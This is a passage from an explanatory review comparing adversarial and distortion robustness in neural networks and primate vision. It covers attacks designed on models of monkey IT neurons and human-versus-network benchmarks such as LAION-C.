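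Salvatore and colleagues find that robust networks accept fewer wrong images, while Tramèr and colleagues find that they ignore more real changes. These findings can both be true, since adversarial training could stop a network from labelling noise a "3" while making it more likely to label an altered 3 a "3" after people have begun to see a 5.

The correlation across 18 networks also can't show that high dimension causes fragility, because adversarial training could affect both. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension. A more direct test would be to train networks to do that without adversarial training, and then measure their robust accuracy.

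## Direct attacks on neurons in the monkey visual system

In the experiments on people, researchers always computed the attack for a network. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to a direct attack on a brain. They recorded from a monkey's visual neurons, trained a network to imitate those neurons, and attacked that network. They then showed the altered images to the monkey and measured how much its neurons' responses changed.

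The recordings came from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Guo and colleagues treat IT cortex as roughly equivalent to the layer just before a network's final classification.

### Six days of refitting

The monkey had two implanted electrode arrays with 99 channels each, and the study used 21 recording sites. Each site picks up the spikes (electrical pulses) of several neurons near one electrode. The researchers repeated the same cycle over six days:

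1. They took a new batch of ImageNet photographs and attacked the model of each site separately. They tried both raising and lowering its predicted response, and kept whichever change had the larger predicted effect.
2. They showed the monkey the clean and altered photographs in shuffled order while it held its gaze still. Each picture lasted 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey.
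3. They counted the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.
4. They retrained the whole model on that day's pictures and responses, and used it to design the next day's attacks.

The model was a ResNet50, adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2, with a new output layer that gave one number for each site. This layer had random weights on the first day, so the first attacks weren't aimed at real neurons. At a budget of 1, the attacks' effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, and it was much larger than the effect of random noise or of blending in another photograph.

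A neuron that has just responded to a picture may respond less to a near-copy. This effect is unlikely to explain the results, because a clean photograph and its altered copy were shown 25 minutes apart on average.

### The sensitivity measure

Let r(x) be a site's response to image x. Its sensitivity at budget ε is the largest change in response that an attack of that size can cause, averaged over images:

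s(ε) = average over x of [ max over δ of length at most ε of | r(x) − r(x + δ) | ]

A neural site's sensitivity is measured in spikes per second, while a network unit's output has no natural scale. Guo and colleagues therefore divided each sensitivity by σ, the standard deviation of that site's or unit's response over many clean images. In an invented example, a site whose response has a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and shifts by 40 under attack has a normalised sensitivity of 1. A network unit with a standard deviation of 0.2 that shifts by 2 has a normalised sensitivity of 10.

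The budgets ran from 1 to 10. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, a change of length 10 moves each pixel value by six or seven steps out of 255, and a change of length 1 moves it by less than one. All of these are well below the length of about 23 that turned a tennis ball into a strawberry, so most of the altered pictures should still have shown the original object.

### What the neurons did

Attacks changed the activity of units in a standard ResNet50 by more than ten times its normal variation. The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than these units, which fits the usual belief that primate vision is more robust than standard networks. But the units of two robust networks, both trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the neural sites.

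All 21 sites responded more strongly as the budget grew from 1 to 10. At one site that the researchers tested in more detail, this happened with most starting photographs.

Guo and colleagues also tested how stable a site's preferences are. Many IT neurons respond more to some kinds of object than to others, and neuroscientists have long used these preferences to describe what the neurons do. For each of 17 sites, they took photographs from the category that the site responded to least and altered them to raise its response. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures raised the sites' average response to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from their preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category.

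The average budget needed to match the favourite category was 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6 between sites. According to the paper's discussion, a budget of 2.5 could completely change a site's preference, but that figure comes from the example site.

### Why imperfect attacks strengthen the result

An attack designed on a model of a neuron is still a transferred attack, so it can miss the image change that would most alter the real neuron's response. As in the experiments on people, this can only overstate the brain's robustness. The monkey's neurons were still slightly more sensitive than the robust networks' units, and a better attack on the neurons could only widen that difference.

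Guo and colleagues also averaged their measurements in a way that tends to underestimate the attacks' effect. They used the previous day's model to predict whether each attack would raise or lower the neuron's response, then counted changes in the predicted direction as positive and changes in the other direction as negative. A neuron's response varies a little between measurements even if the attack does nothing, so averaging only the sizes of the changes would exaggerate the effect. When the changes are signed, this noise tends to cancel out, and every wrong prediction lowers the estimate.

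The networks' sensitivities could also be too low, since an attack on a network can miss the most effective perturbation. This is less of a concern because the researchers attacked each unit directly from 100 random starting points and kept the best result. Still, the difference between the robust networks and the neurons was slight, so the title's phrase "may already be as robust" is a fairer summary than the discussion's statement that robust networks have "already exceeded" the neurons.

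Later theory suggests that the neurons' true sensitivity could be much higher. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain why a model can predict neurons well and still be bad at designing images that drive them. Photographs vary a lot in their coarse features and very little in their finest ones. A model can therefore give the fine features far too much weight without hurting its predictions on photographs, but an attack based on those weights concentrates its limited changes to the image on details that don't affect the neuron.

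An invented example shows how large the loss can be. A neuron's response depends on a coarse feature with a weight of 1 and on a fine feature with a weight of 0. Across photographs, the coarse feature varies by 10 and the fine one by 0.1. The fitted model gives the coarse feature the correct weight but gives the fine one a weight of 3. Its predictions for photographs still have a correlation above 0.999 with the neuron's responses. The model predicts that an attack of length 1 along its weights will change the response by 3.16, but the real neuron's response changes by only 0.32. The best possible attack of the same length would have changed it by 1.

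Guo and colleagues refitted the model daily, so it learned from the responses to its failed attacks. This should have reduced this problem, but six days of refitting probably did not eliminate it.

### From single sites to perception

Unlike a classifier's label, a neuron's response can't be correct or incorrect. If a recording site responds to fur-like texture and an attack adds a faint fur-like texture, the site is working normally when it responds. Guo and colleagues measured how much responses change, which bears on robustness only if later stages of the brain use those responses in a way that preserves the change.

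They offer two explanations for why neurons are easily disturbed when perception seems stable. Primate perception may not be robust, in which case the right attack would expose the weakness. Or the brain may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area.

Averaging is the simplest form of correction, and whether it works depends on whether neurons are vulnerable to the same patterns. Suppose 100 sites carry the same signal, a later stage averages them, and an attack of a given size can move any one of them by 1 unit. If each site is vulnerable to a different, unrelated pattern, an attack on all of them has to combine 100 patterns within the same total size. For small changes, it can then move every site, and therefore the average, by at most 1/√100, or 0.1, units. If all the sites are vulnerable to the same pattern, one change moves them all by 1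 unit, and averaging gives no protection. Guo and colleagues designed a separate attack for each site and do not report how far each attack moved the other sites.

The natural variability of neurons may also help protect against attacks. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) studied networks whose early responses vary randomly, like those of neurons. Under weak attacks, the responses to an attacked image overlapped with the normal spread of responses to the clean one, so later layers had little basis for telling them apart. This variability protected the networks less than adversarial training did. It would also be a poor defence against the largest effects found by Guo and colleagues, which pushed sites beyond their usual response to the pictures that activate them most.

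The recordings were too brief to rule out a third kind of correction. Spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds mostly reflect the first sweep of signals through the visual system. Kriegeskorte (2015) reviews evidence that IT neurons in monkeys distinguish individual faces more clearly after this first sweep, and that in people strong divisions between categories appear only after 200 milliseconds. He suggests that signals passing back and forth between neurons might correct a rough first estimate. If so, a site that responds wrongly at 100 milliseconds could respond correctly by 300.

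Guo and colleagues ran one test on people, showing 50 online participants two pictures in quick succession and asking whether they were identical. When the only difference was an attack of length 1, participants were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had designed these changes for one monkey's neurons, so for the participants this was another transferred attack. The monkey's only task was to look at a dot, so the experiment did not test whether it noticed the changes. The results therefore do not establish that neurons react to changes that perception misses.

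The sample is also small, with one monkey, 21 sites and two robust networks. The number of sites is less of a concern because all of them were sensitive. Testing a second monkey would be more informative than testing another 20 sites in the same one.

### Face neurons and the choice of guide

In an earlier study, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested neurons and people on the same altered pictures and reached a more reassuring result. They altered human faces to make them pass for monkey faces. They recorded from face-selective IT neurons in two monkeys and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of face using the neurons' combined responses. The changes to the images were much larger than Guo and colleagues', with ℓ2 lengths of about 21 to 43.

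Images made to fool networks had almost no effect on the neurons or on people, even at the largest size. Images designed with a model of the neurons worked better, but the classifier classified only 19% of them as monkey faces. The best method used an image generator to make each face more like a monkey's and succeeded 21% of the time. A control that turned the generator's changes upside down succeeded 16% of the time, which was not significantly lower.

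People's responses to the pictures matched the neurons' responses about as closely as differences between individuals allowed. This match is good evidence that the joint response of many IT neurons reflects what people see, and that joint response was hard to change. However, Yuan and colleagues based their model of the neurons on a standard network and fitted it only to unaltered pictures. The model failed to predict how the neurons would respond to the altered pictures, so the attack may have had little effect only because the model was inaccurate.

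Later experiments make that explanation more likely. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard ResNet50 and a robust one to the same IT sites in two monkeys. The two models predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from images meant to suppress a site to images meant to excite it, and measured how closely the site's actual responses matched the intended ones.

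| Model that designed the images | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The figures are average correlations over the five most reliable sites in each animal. When the researchers made images on which the two models disagreed, only the robust model's predictions rose and fell with the real responses.

An expanded version of the experiment covered five monkeys, three visual areas and ten networks. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports that adversarially trained networks of two designs drove the neurons as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince's team as reporting the same advantage for robust networks.

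McNeal and Ratan Murty found a similar weakness in models that predict human brain scans. They applied Guo and colleagues' sensitivity measure to models built on 14 standard networks. These models predicted the scans about equally well, but image changes of length 1 shifted their predictions considerably, and an attack on one model often failed on the others. If these attacks exploited something in the brain, they should have worked on all the models. Models built on robust networks were much more stable.

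### Moving several sites at once

In a 2025 study of monkeys, Gaziv and colleagues targeted whole groups of neurons. On the first day, they recorded responses to about 10,000 photographs and fitted a robust ResNet50 to a group of about ten IT sites. Overnight, they used the model to alter new photographs in order to shift the group's response in a chosen pattern, such as raising the response at site 1 without changing the others. The next day, they showed the altered photographs to the monkey.

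In one group of seven sites, the researchers raised the response of one site at a time while the others stayed close to normal. The first site they targeted normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, but averaged 514 in response to the altered pictures. Different sites therefore have at least partly separate weaknesses, which is the condition under which averaging across sites protects the brain.

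But Gaziv and colleagues could also shift the responses of several sites together. Over four experiments in three monkeys, the shift in the chosen direction averaged 2.7σ, compared with a normal range of about 4σ from lowest to highest response. This was 2.6 times the size of the unintended shifts. An attacker who targets several sites together can therefore overcome some of the protection that averaging gives against an attack on a single site.

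Averaging over time might even help the attacker, because the unintended shifts differed from picture to picture and partly cancelled out, while the intended shift stayed the same. Averaged over several pictures, the intended shift was 4.9 times as large as the unintended ones. The method also worked when the pictures imitated natural viewing, with eight parts of a scene appearing for about 180 milliseconds each.

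The results don't give a robustness score, because the researchers limited the side effects on other sites, not the size of the change to the picture. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but this is their own impression, not the result of a perception test. They suggest that many different IT responses may produce the same experience, so a large shift in those responses could go unnoticed. Ten sites are also a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT.

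### Weaknesses peculiar to one brain

Kriegeskorte had raised the possibility of such attacks in 2015. He argued that any system that learns from limited examples, including a brain, probably has adversarial images. These images might be specific to one brain, so that an image made to fool one person would not fool another. He also argued that the standard way to find them requires full knowledge of the system's connections, which no method of studying the brain could provide.

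Guo and colleagues' results support the idea that the weaknesses exist and that ordinary tests miss them, but don't show that the weaknesses are peculiar to one animal. Testing this would require fitting a model to one monkey, designing images that change that monkey's choices in a recognition task, and showing the same images to a second monkey. If the images fooled only the first monkey, Kriegeskorte would also be right that the weaknesses differ between individuals.

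He also doubted that such weaknesses would matter much in practice, because vision has to work under natural conditions, not against an attacker who knows every connection and can hold an image perfectly still on the retina. Gaziv and colleagues' sequences of pictures suggest that the image does not need to be as still as he thought, although their monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point.

### Robust networks and monkeys sort images differently

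Robust networks are good for designing images that drive neurons, but they may not use the same information as the brain to recognise objects. Reznik and colleagues caution that a partial match between a network and a brain could be enough to control neurons. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested the match differently in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*.

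Their measure compares two observers on a pair of categories, such as cars and planes. For each observer, they find the weighted sum of neural responses (or network units) that best separates the two categories. This gives every image a score, the decision variable, which is high for an obvious car and low for an obvious plane. They then correlate the two observers' scores across the images of one category. A high correlation means the cars that look most plane-like to one observer also look plane-like to the other. They repeat this for every pair of categories, average the results and correct for noise.

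The neural data came from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. Qian and colleagues combined 100 neurons per monkey from IT and V4, an earlier visual area, and compared them with 43 standard networks and nine robust ones.

| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Standard networks and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Robust networks and monkeys | 0.27 |
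| Robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks more similar to each other but did not bring them closer to monkeys. The high agreement among robust networks is another reason to expect an attack on one to work better on another than on a person. The correlation between monkeys was 0.57, so they may also have the individual quirks that Kriegeskorte had in mind, though recording different neurons in each animal may partly explain why the correlation was below 1.

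These results seem to conflict with those of Prince and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Qian and colleagues used unaltered pictures and each network's unmodified last layer before classification. Prince and colleagues fitted the networks to individual neurons, which let them pick out whatever brain-like features a network had, and then tested small changes around particular photographs. A robust network could contain the features that IT neurons respond to but weight them differently when classifying objects.

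## Laboratory comparisons on noisy, blurred and obstructed images

A distortion changes an image by a fixed procedure, such as adding random noise, blurring the image or covering part of it. The procedure doesn't depend on how a network or a person responds, so experimenters don't have to choose which one to attack. They can have both label the same images and compare their scores directly.

Distortions measure only typical performance, not the worst case, because random noise almost never produces the most harmful change. On a 224×224 image, random noise is spread about evenly over 150,528 independent directions. Noise of length 30 therefore moves the image by only about 30/√150,528, or 0.08, along any one of them. An attacker who knows a harmful direction can move the image the full 30 along it, nearly 400 times as far. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, random noise of that length barely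 affected people, while the best attack usually changed their answers.

Distortions can also unintentionally favour either humans or networks. Experimenters choose the type and strength of distortion and which networks to test, and some networks have been trained on similarly distorted images. These choices explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

### The human lead in 2017 and 2018

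In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people recruited online to tell ten breeds of dog apart. People first browsed 25 clear photographs of each breed and could look at them again during the test. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet were trained further on the same 250 photographs. People and networks did about equally well on clear pictures, but people did much better on blurred and noisy ones. People still did better than networks that had also been trained on blurred or noisy copies.

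Part of that lead may come from the procedure. Dodge and Karam showed each picture first at its heaviest distortion. A right answer also counted as right at every milder level, while a wrong answer meant the picture came back later in a milder version. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would score 10% at the heaviest level but 41% by the fifth, because each return allows a new guess. The networks followed the same rule, but those not trained on distorted pictures called most of the heavily distorted dogs one or two breeds, and a network gains nothing from another try if it repeats its answer.

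Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues reported a larger laboratory comparison in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They tested twelve distortions, most on five or six people each, and collected 82,880 trials. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and the person chose one of 16 everyday categories such as "dog", "oven" or "truck". ImageNet has over a hundred labels for dog breeds alone, so the researchers added up each network's probabilities for all the labels within a category.

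People and the three networks did about equally well when the pictures lost their colour or had their colours swapped. People did better on all the other distortions, with a small lead for low contrast and a large one for noise, blur and rotation. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks also gave the same few answers more often, and one network labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

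The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures from the start. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, which shows that this type of network can cope with heavy noise or blur. Dodge and Karam's retrained networks did not achieve this, but they were trained on only 250 photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet, or roughly 240,000 photographs.

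Training on some distortions did not carry over to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored near chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, although the two look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight distortions scored only 11% to 14% on a kind of noise they had not been trained on. Chance was about 6%, and a specialised network scored over 70%. People had presumably never practised on most of these distortions either, so their advantage in 2018 was in handling unfamiliar ones.

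### Larger training sets narrow the gap

Three years later, a partly overlapping team repeated the comparison with 52 networks and 17 sets of pictures in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). Twelve sets were based on the earlier distortions, and the other five included sketches, silhouettes and photographs restyled as paintings. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials, again seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds.

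The best networks now beat people on most of the 17 sets. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures had a higher average accuracy than people across all 17. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did much better than similar ones trained on ImageNet's standard set of about 1.2 million, and they also beat a small vision transformer trained only on that smaller set.

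Adversarial training did not have the same benefit. Among the five robust ResNet-50 networks in the 2021 study, those trained more strongly to resist attacks did worse on random distortions. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. At least for ResNet-50 networks, then, rank on an adversarial robustness leaderboard is a poor guide to how well a network will handle noise or rotation.

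Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, reported that many newer networks also beat people at recognising objects in noise confined to a chosen band of spatial frequencies, which correspond to coarse or fine detail. The networks did so even though earlier work of this kind had found that networks rely on a wider and less stable band than people, who use a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The researchers attribute the improvement to larger networks, larger training datasets and training on pictures together with text. Their conference abstract gives no accuracies, so the size of the lead is unknown.

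### LAION-C

By 2025 the best networks were scoring too well on ImageNet-C, the standard collection of distorted ImageNet photographs, for it to separate them clearly. It applies common corruptions such as blur, noise and frost at five fixed strengths. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six stranger distortions, also at five strengths each:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
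- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes, which keep the colours but break up the outlines.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the squares in a 14×14 grid in an alternating pattern.
- **Geometric shapes** scatters 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures over the picture.
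- **Stickers** scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

Nineteen students labelled the pictures in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 categories. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision networks on the same task, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept images. They published full accuracies for 16 of the networks and both general-purpose models. The table shows accuracies averaged over the five distortion strengths, and its last column is for a network they retrained on the distortions.

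| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | GPT-4o | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 89.8% |
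| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 67.4% |

The best networks roughly matched the best people on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched pictures. On the other three distortions, the networks led by 18 to 41 percentage points. This reverses the 2018 results, although networks and people still tend to make mistakes on different pictures.

The "best person" varied across the six distortions, because each student saw only two of them. About six students took each test, which had 300 pictures. An accuracy measured on 300 pictures has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the highest of six such scores tends to be inflated by luck. The human lead of 4 points on mosaics could therefore be due to chance, but the networks' leads on the luminance checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers are far too large for that.

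The choice of network matters even more. EVA, a very large vision transformer, had the highest average over all six distortions, at 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. Seven of the 16 networks with published scores beat the average person, two of them by less than a percentage point. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, so anyone who had tested people against that network alone would have concluded that human vision was still much more robust.

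GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both beat the average person overall but did worse on mosaics and glitched pictures. When GPT-4o got a sticker picture wrong, it had usually named something on the stickers and missed the scene behind them. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The designers' choice of distortions also influenced the result. They began with a larger pool and kept the ones that challenged networks, which should have favoured people. But they also wanted pictures that people would find hard, and they set the maximum strength at the point where either people or an ordinary vision transformer did no better than guessing. The overall averages of 67.5% and 47.0% therefore depend on this mixture, and different distortions or strengths could widen or reverse the gap.

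### How much information the distorted pictures contain

To test whether low scores on LAION-C meant that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to name the object, Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions applied. Its accuracy on images distorted with vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6% overall, and from 19% to 90% at the strongest setting. People averaged 43.6% on this distortion, so both they and the original network had left much of the available information unused.

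Some of the hardest images may be close to unreadable. Even after the extra training, the network scored under 48% on the strongest mosaics and about 14% on the strongest stickers, where guessing gives 6%. Longer or better training might raise these scores, so they don't prove that the images have lost the information needed to recognize them.

Li and colleagues treat the retrained network's scores as a practical ceiling for networks without this training. The ceiling is only approximate, since a network without the training scored higher on the luminance checkerboard (98.6%) than the retrained network did (97.8%). Li and colleagues also expect that the retrained network used cues that people would not. The test shows that the images retain enough information to predict the label, but not necessarily a recognisable view of the object.

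The same distinction applies to Geirhos and colleagues' specialised networks from 2018. With enough training, a network can beat people on almost any fixed type of image distortion, so the comparison is informative about robustness only if the network has not had that training.

### Whether the networks had seen the distortions before

Networks that learn from pictures collected across the web are trained on many poor-quality photographs. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C, with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage. Some of the progress between 2018 and 2021 may therefore have come from training on similar images rather than from a new ability to handle unfamiliar ones. People also have some experience with these conditions, because they have seen blurred photographs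 and looked through rain.

The researchers designed LAION-C to remove this advantage and offer three kinds of evidence that it does. First, they could readily find web images like those in ImageNet-C. Second, networks perform worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Third, the statistics of LAION-C are further from those of LAION, at a distance of about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The researchers measured this distance with FID, which Bartoldson and colleagues had also used to grade artificial images.

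The difficulty of the test is weak evidence that the images were unfamiliar, because covering 90% of an object makes it hard to recognise however familiar the covering is. The FID comparison is better evidence, but it measures whole collections, and a collection could still contain a few thousand similar pictures. Photomosaics and "glitch art", for example, are established styles of image on the web. But people did about as well as the networks on mosaics and glitched pictures, so familiarity with those styles can't explain the networks' largest leads.

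A different kind of training might explain some of the lead on stickers. EVA learned by masked image modelling, in which the network has to work out what hidden patches of a picture contain. This is similar to practising on pictures covered in small patches. EVA scored 53.4% on stickers, and a second, smaller EVA network scored 40.6%. The average person scored 29.1%. The five networks in the table of full results that learned to match pictures with captions, a method called CLIP, scored between 19% and 25%. The EVA networks also trained on far fewer pictures, between 30 and 38 million in this stage of training, compared with two billion for some of the CLIP networks. The training method therefore seems to matter more here than the number of pictures.

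Masked training can't explain all of the results, because all five CLIP networks also beat the average person on geometric shapes, and a CLIP network had the best score on the luminance checkerboard. Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers do well on the checkerboard because they process an image in separate patches and can extract information from light and dark squares independently, but they did not test this explanation.

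### Background cues

The strongest stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think that some networks succeed on heavily covered pictures by using the background still visible between the stickers. A few bits of blue water, for example, would make "boat" or "fish" more likely than "chair". The stickers cover the background as much as the object, but the background often fills more of the picture, so more of it stays visible.

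If this is right, part of the networks' lead comes from guessing objects from their surroundings. That works on ImageNet photographs, where the networks learned which surroundings go with which objects, but it would fail for an object in an unusual setting, such as a boat on a trailer. People can use backgrounds too, and the experiment did not measure how much networks or people relied on them.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) cut the main object out of each of 2,055 ImageNet photographs and placed it on a plain black background or one of two cloudy noise patterns. The strongest network they tested, the largest version of DINOv2, had been trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. It mislabelled 8% to 13% of the photographs it had labelled correctly before the change. ResNet-50 mislabelled 19% to 22% of its own on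 the noise patterns and 18% on black.

Strong networks therefore don't depend on the background when they can see the object clearly. The cut-out test didn't measure what they do when stickers cover nearly all of the object, and no people took it. A more direct experiment would remove the background, put stickers on the objects, and test both people and networks. If the networks' lead disappeared, that would support Li and colleagues' explanation.

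### Two studies that favour people

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared people with networks on photographs covered by a pattern of coloured hexagons. The pattern's opacity ranged from 0 (invisible) to 128, on a scale where 255 would hide the picture completely. Six people labelled 25 photographs at each of four opacities, choosing from ten very different categories with no time limit.

| Observer | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
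|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 retrained on similar patterns | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2, base size | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| Standard vision transformer | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

The researchers conclude that people were more robust at every opacity, but their figures support this only at 128. Three of the five networks beat people at 64, and the retrained ResNet-50 did so again at 96. That network had been trained on triangles in the same colours at opacity 64, an advantage the people lacked.

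Even the human lead at the highest opacity, about 6 points over the best network, is uncertain. Six people gave 25 answers each, so their score of 93.3% means ten errors in 150 answers. The standard error of that score is about 2 points if the answers are independent, but it could be as high as 5 if everyone saw the same 25 photographs and tended to fail on the same ones.

The comparison with humans also left out the strongest networks. On ImageNet's full list of a thousand labels, the hexagon pattern at opacity 128 made the base-size DINOv2 lose 60% of its correct answers, while the largest DINOv2 lost 18%. If the error rate with ten labels fell in the same proportion, the largest version would score about 96%, slightly higher than the people did. This is a rough estimate, since errors may not shrink equally on easy and hard tasks, but it suggests that choosing a different network could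 change whether humans or networks score higher.

The other study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), is much larger and harder to dismiss. It tested 7,718 people online with 14 distortions, including four kinds of noise and six kinds of blur. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and people chose among 16 categories. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a qualification test or hidden checks, and collected about 70,000 answers on distorted pictures.

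Their main innovation was in how they measured severity. The same setting can affect two photographs very differently. Brightening hides the object in a picture that is already bright, for example, but can reveal it in a dark one. For each altered picture, Shen and colleagues therefore calculated its visual information fidelity (VIF), a standard estimate of how much of the original visual information a person could still extract. They defined the visual change as:

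v = 1 − VIF

where 0 means no loss and 1 means that all the visual information is gone. They fitted a curve of accuracy against v for people and for each network, and took the area under the curve as the average accuracy over the full range.

No network matched people's accuracy at every level of visual change, and people's lead was largest for blur. On median blur, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 53% accuracy, while the published figures imply an average of about 84% for people. Retraining that network on about 12,000 distorted pictures raised its average to 69%. On Gaussian noise, the three best networks overtook people, but only when v exceeded 0.85. One of the three had adversarial training. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that such training harmed ResNet-50 networks, but a larger network of a newer design can still cope well with noise after it.

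### Why the results differ

People outperformed neural networks in Shen and colleagues' study, where they had 0.2 seconds to look at each image, but did worse than the networks on LAION-C, where they had 2.5 seconds. Viewing time therefore cannot explain the difference.

The types of distortion explain more of the difference between the two results. People had their biggest advantage on blurs, which made up six of Shen and colleagues' 14 distortions but are absent from LAION-C. Networks had their biggest advantage on three LAION-C distortions, two that cover the object and one that changes brightness square by square. Both results could be correct if people are better at reading blurred pictures and the best networks are better at piecing together fragments.

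The comparison also depends on how severely the images are damaged. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy stayed high as the pictures got worse, then fell quickly beyond some point. The best networks' advantage on noisy images came after that drop. A test made up mostly of very damaged pictures will therefore favour networks, while one that samples the whole range evenly will favour people. Most of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images are severely damaged, with almost none below a visual change of 0.5. The pattern has exceptions, such as LAION-C's strongest vertical lines, on which people beat every network.

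Human accuracy can vary widely with the severity of the obstruction. In the hexagon test, the patterns are at most half opaque, so the object always shows through, and people scored at least 93%. LAION-C's geometric shapes hide 62% to 93% of the object, and people averaged 34%. The hexagon test was also easier for people because it has only ten very different categories, so a rough outline or a patch of colour is often enough to rule out the other nine.

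Shen and colleagues also used a demanding standard for matching people. They scored each network with an index:

index = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

A network reaches 1 only if it does at least as well as people at every level of visual change, and its leads don't count towards the index. Suppose a network trailed people by one point up to v = 0.85 and led them by 20 points beyond that (invented numbers). It would be about 2 points more accurate on average, but its index would be just under 1, so it would count as failing to match people. A second index measures how far networks exceed people, and on noise it was above zero for the best ones. The blur results don't depend on how leads are counted, because the networks trailed people by wide margins.

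The studies also tested different networks. Many of Shen and colleagues' 21 networks were versions of ResNet-50, and their only CLIP network was a small one. They included the largest DINOv2 but no EVA network. The choice of weaker networks can't fully explain why people did better in their study, because networks from a family trained on 940 million pictures also trailed people there, despite being among the strongest in the 2021 comparison.

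The evidence suggests that neither people nor networks are more robust overall. The best networks handle covered objects and uneven brightness better than people do, at least on ImageNet photographs, and they have roughly caught up on several other distortions. People's clearest remaining advantage is on blurred images, but the networks tested date from 2023 or earlier. Shen and colleagues have published their human data and code, so researchers can check whether newer networks have closed that gap too.

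## Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

A network and a person can have the same accuracy without making the same mistakes. Suppose each labels 80% of a set of distorted images correctly. If they fail on the same 20%, the person's mistakes are a good guide to the network's. But the network might instead fail on images that the person finds easy, and people would not expect those mistakes.

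### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, written κ (kappa). It adapts a statistic that social scientists use to check how well two raters agree. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong labels.

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

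The expected agreement is what two observers would reach if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies p and q, it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If two observers each label 80 of 100 images correctly and their errors are unrelated, both would be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. The value of κ then depends on how many images they both actually get wrong.

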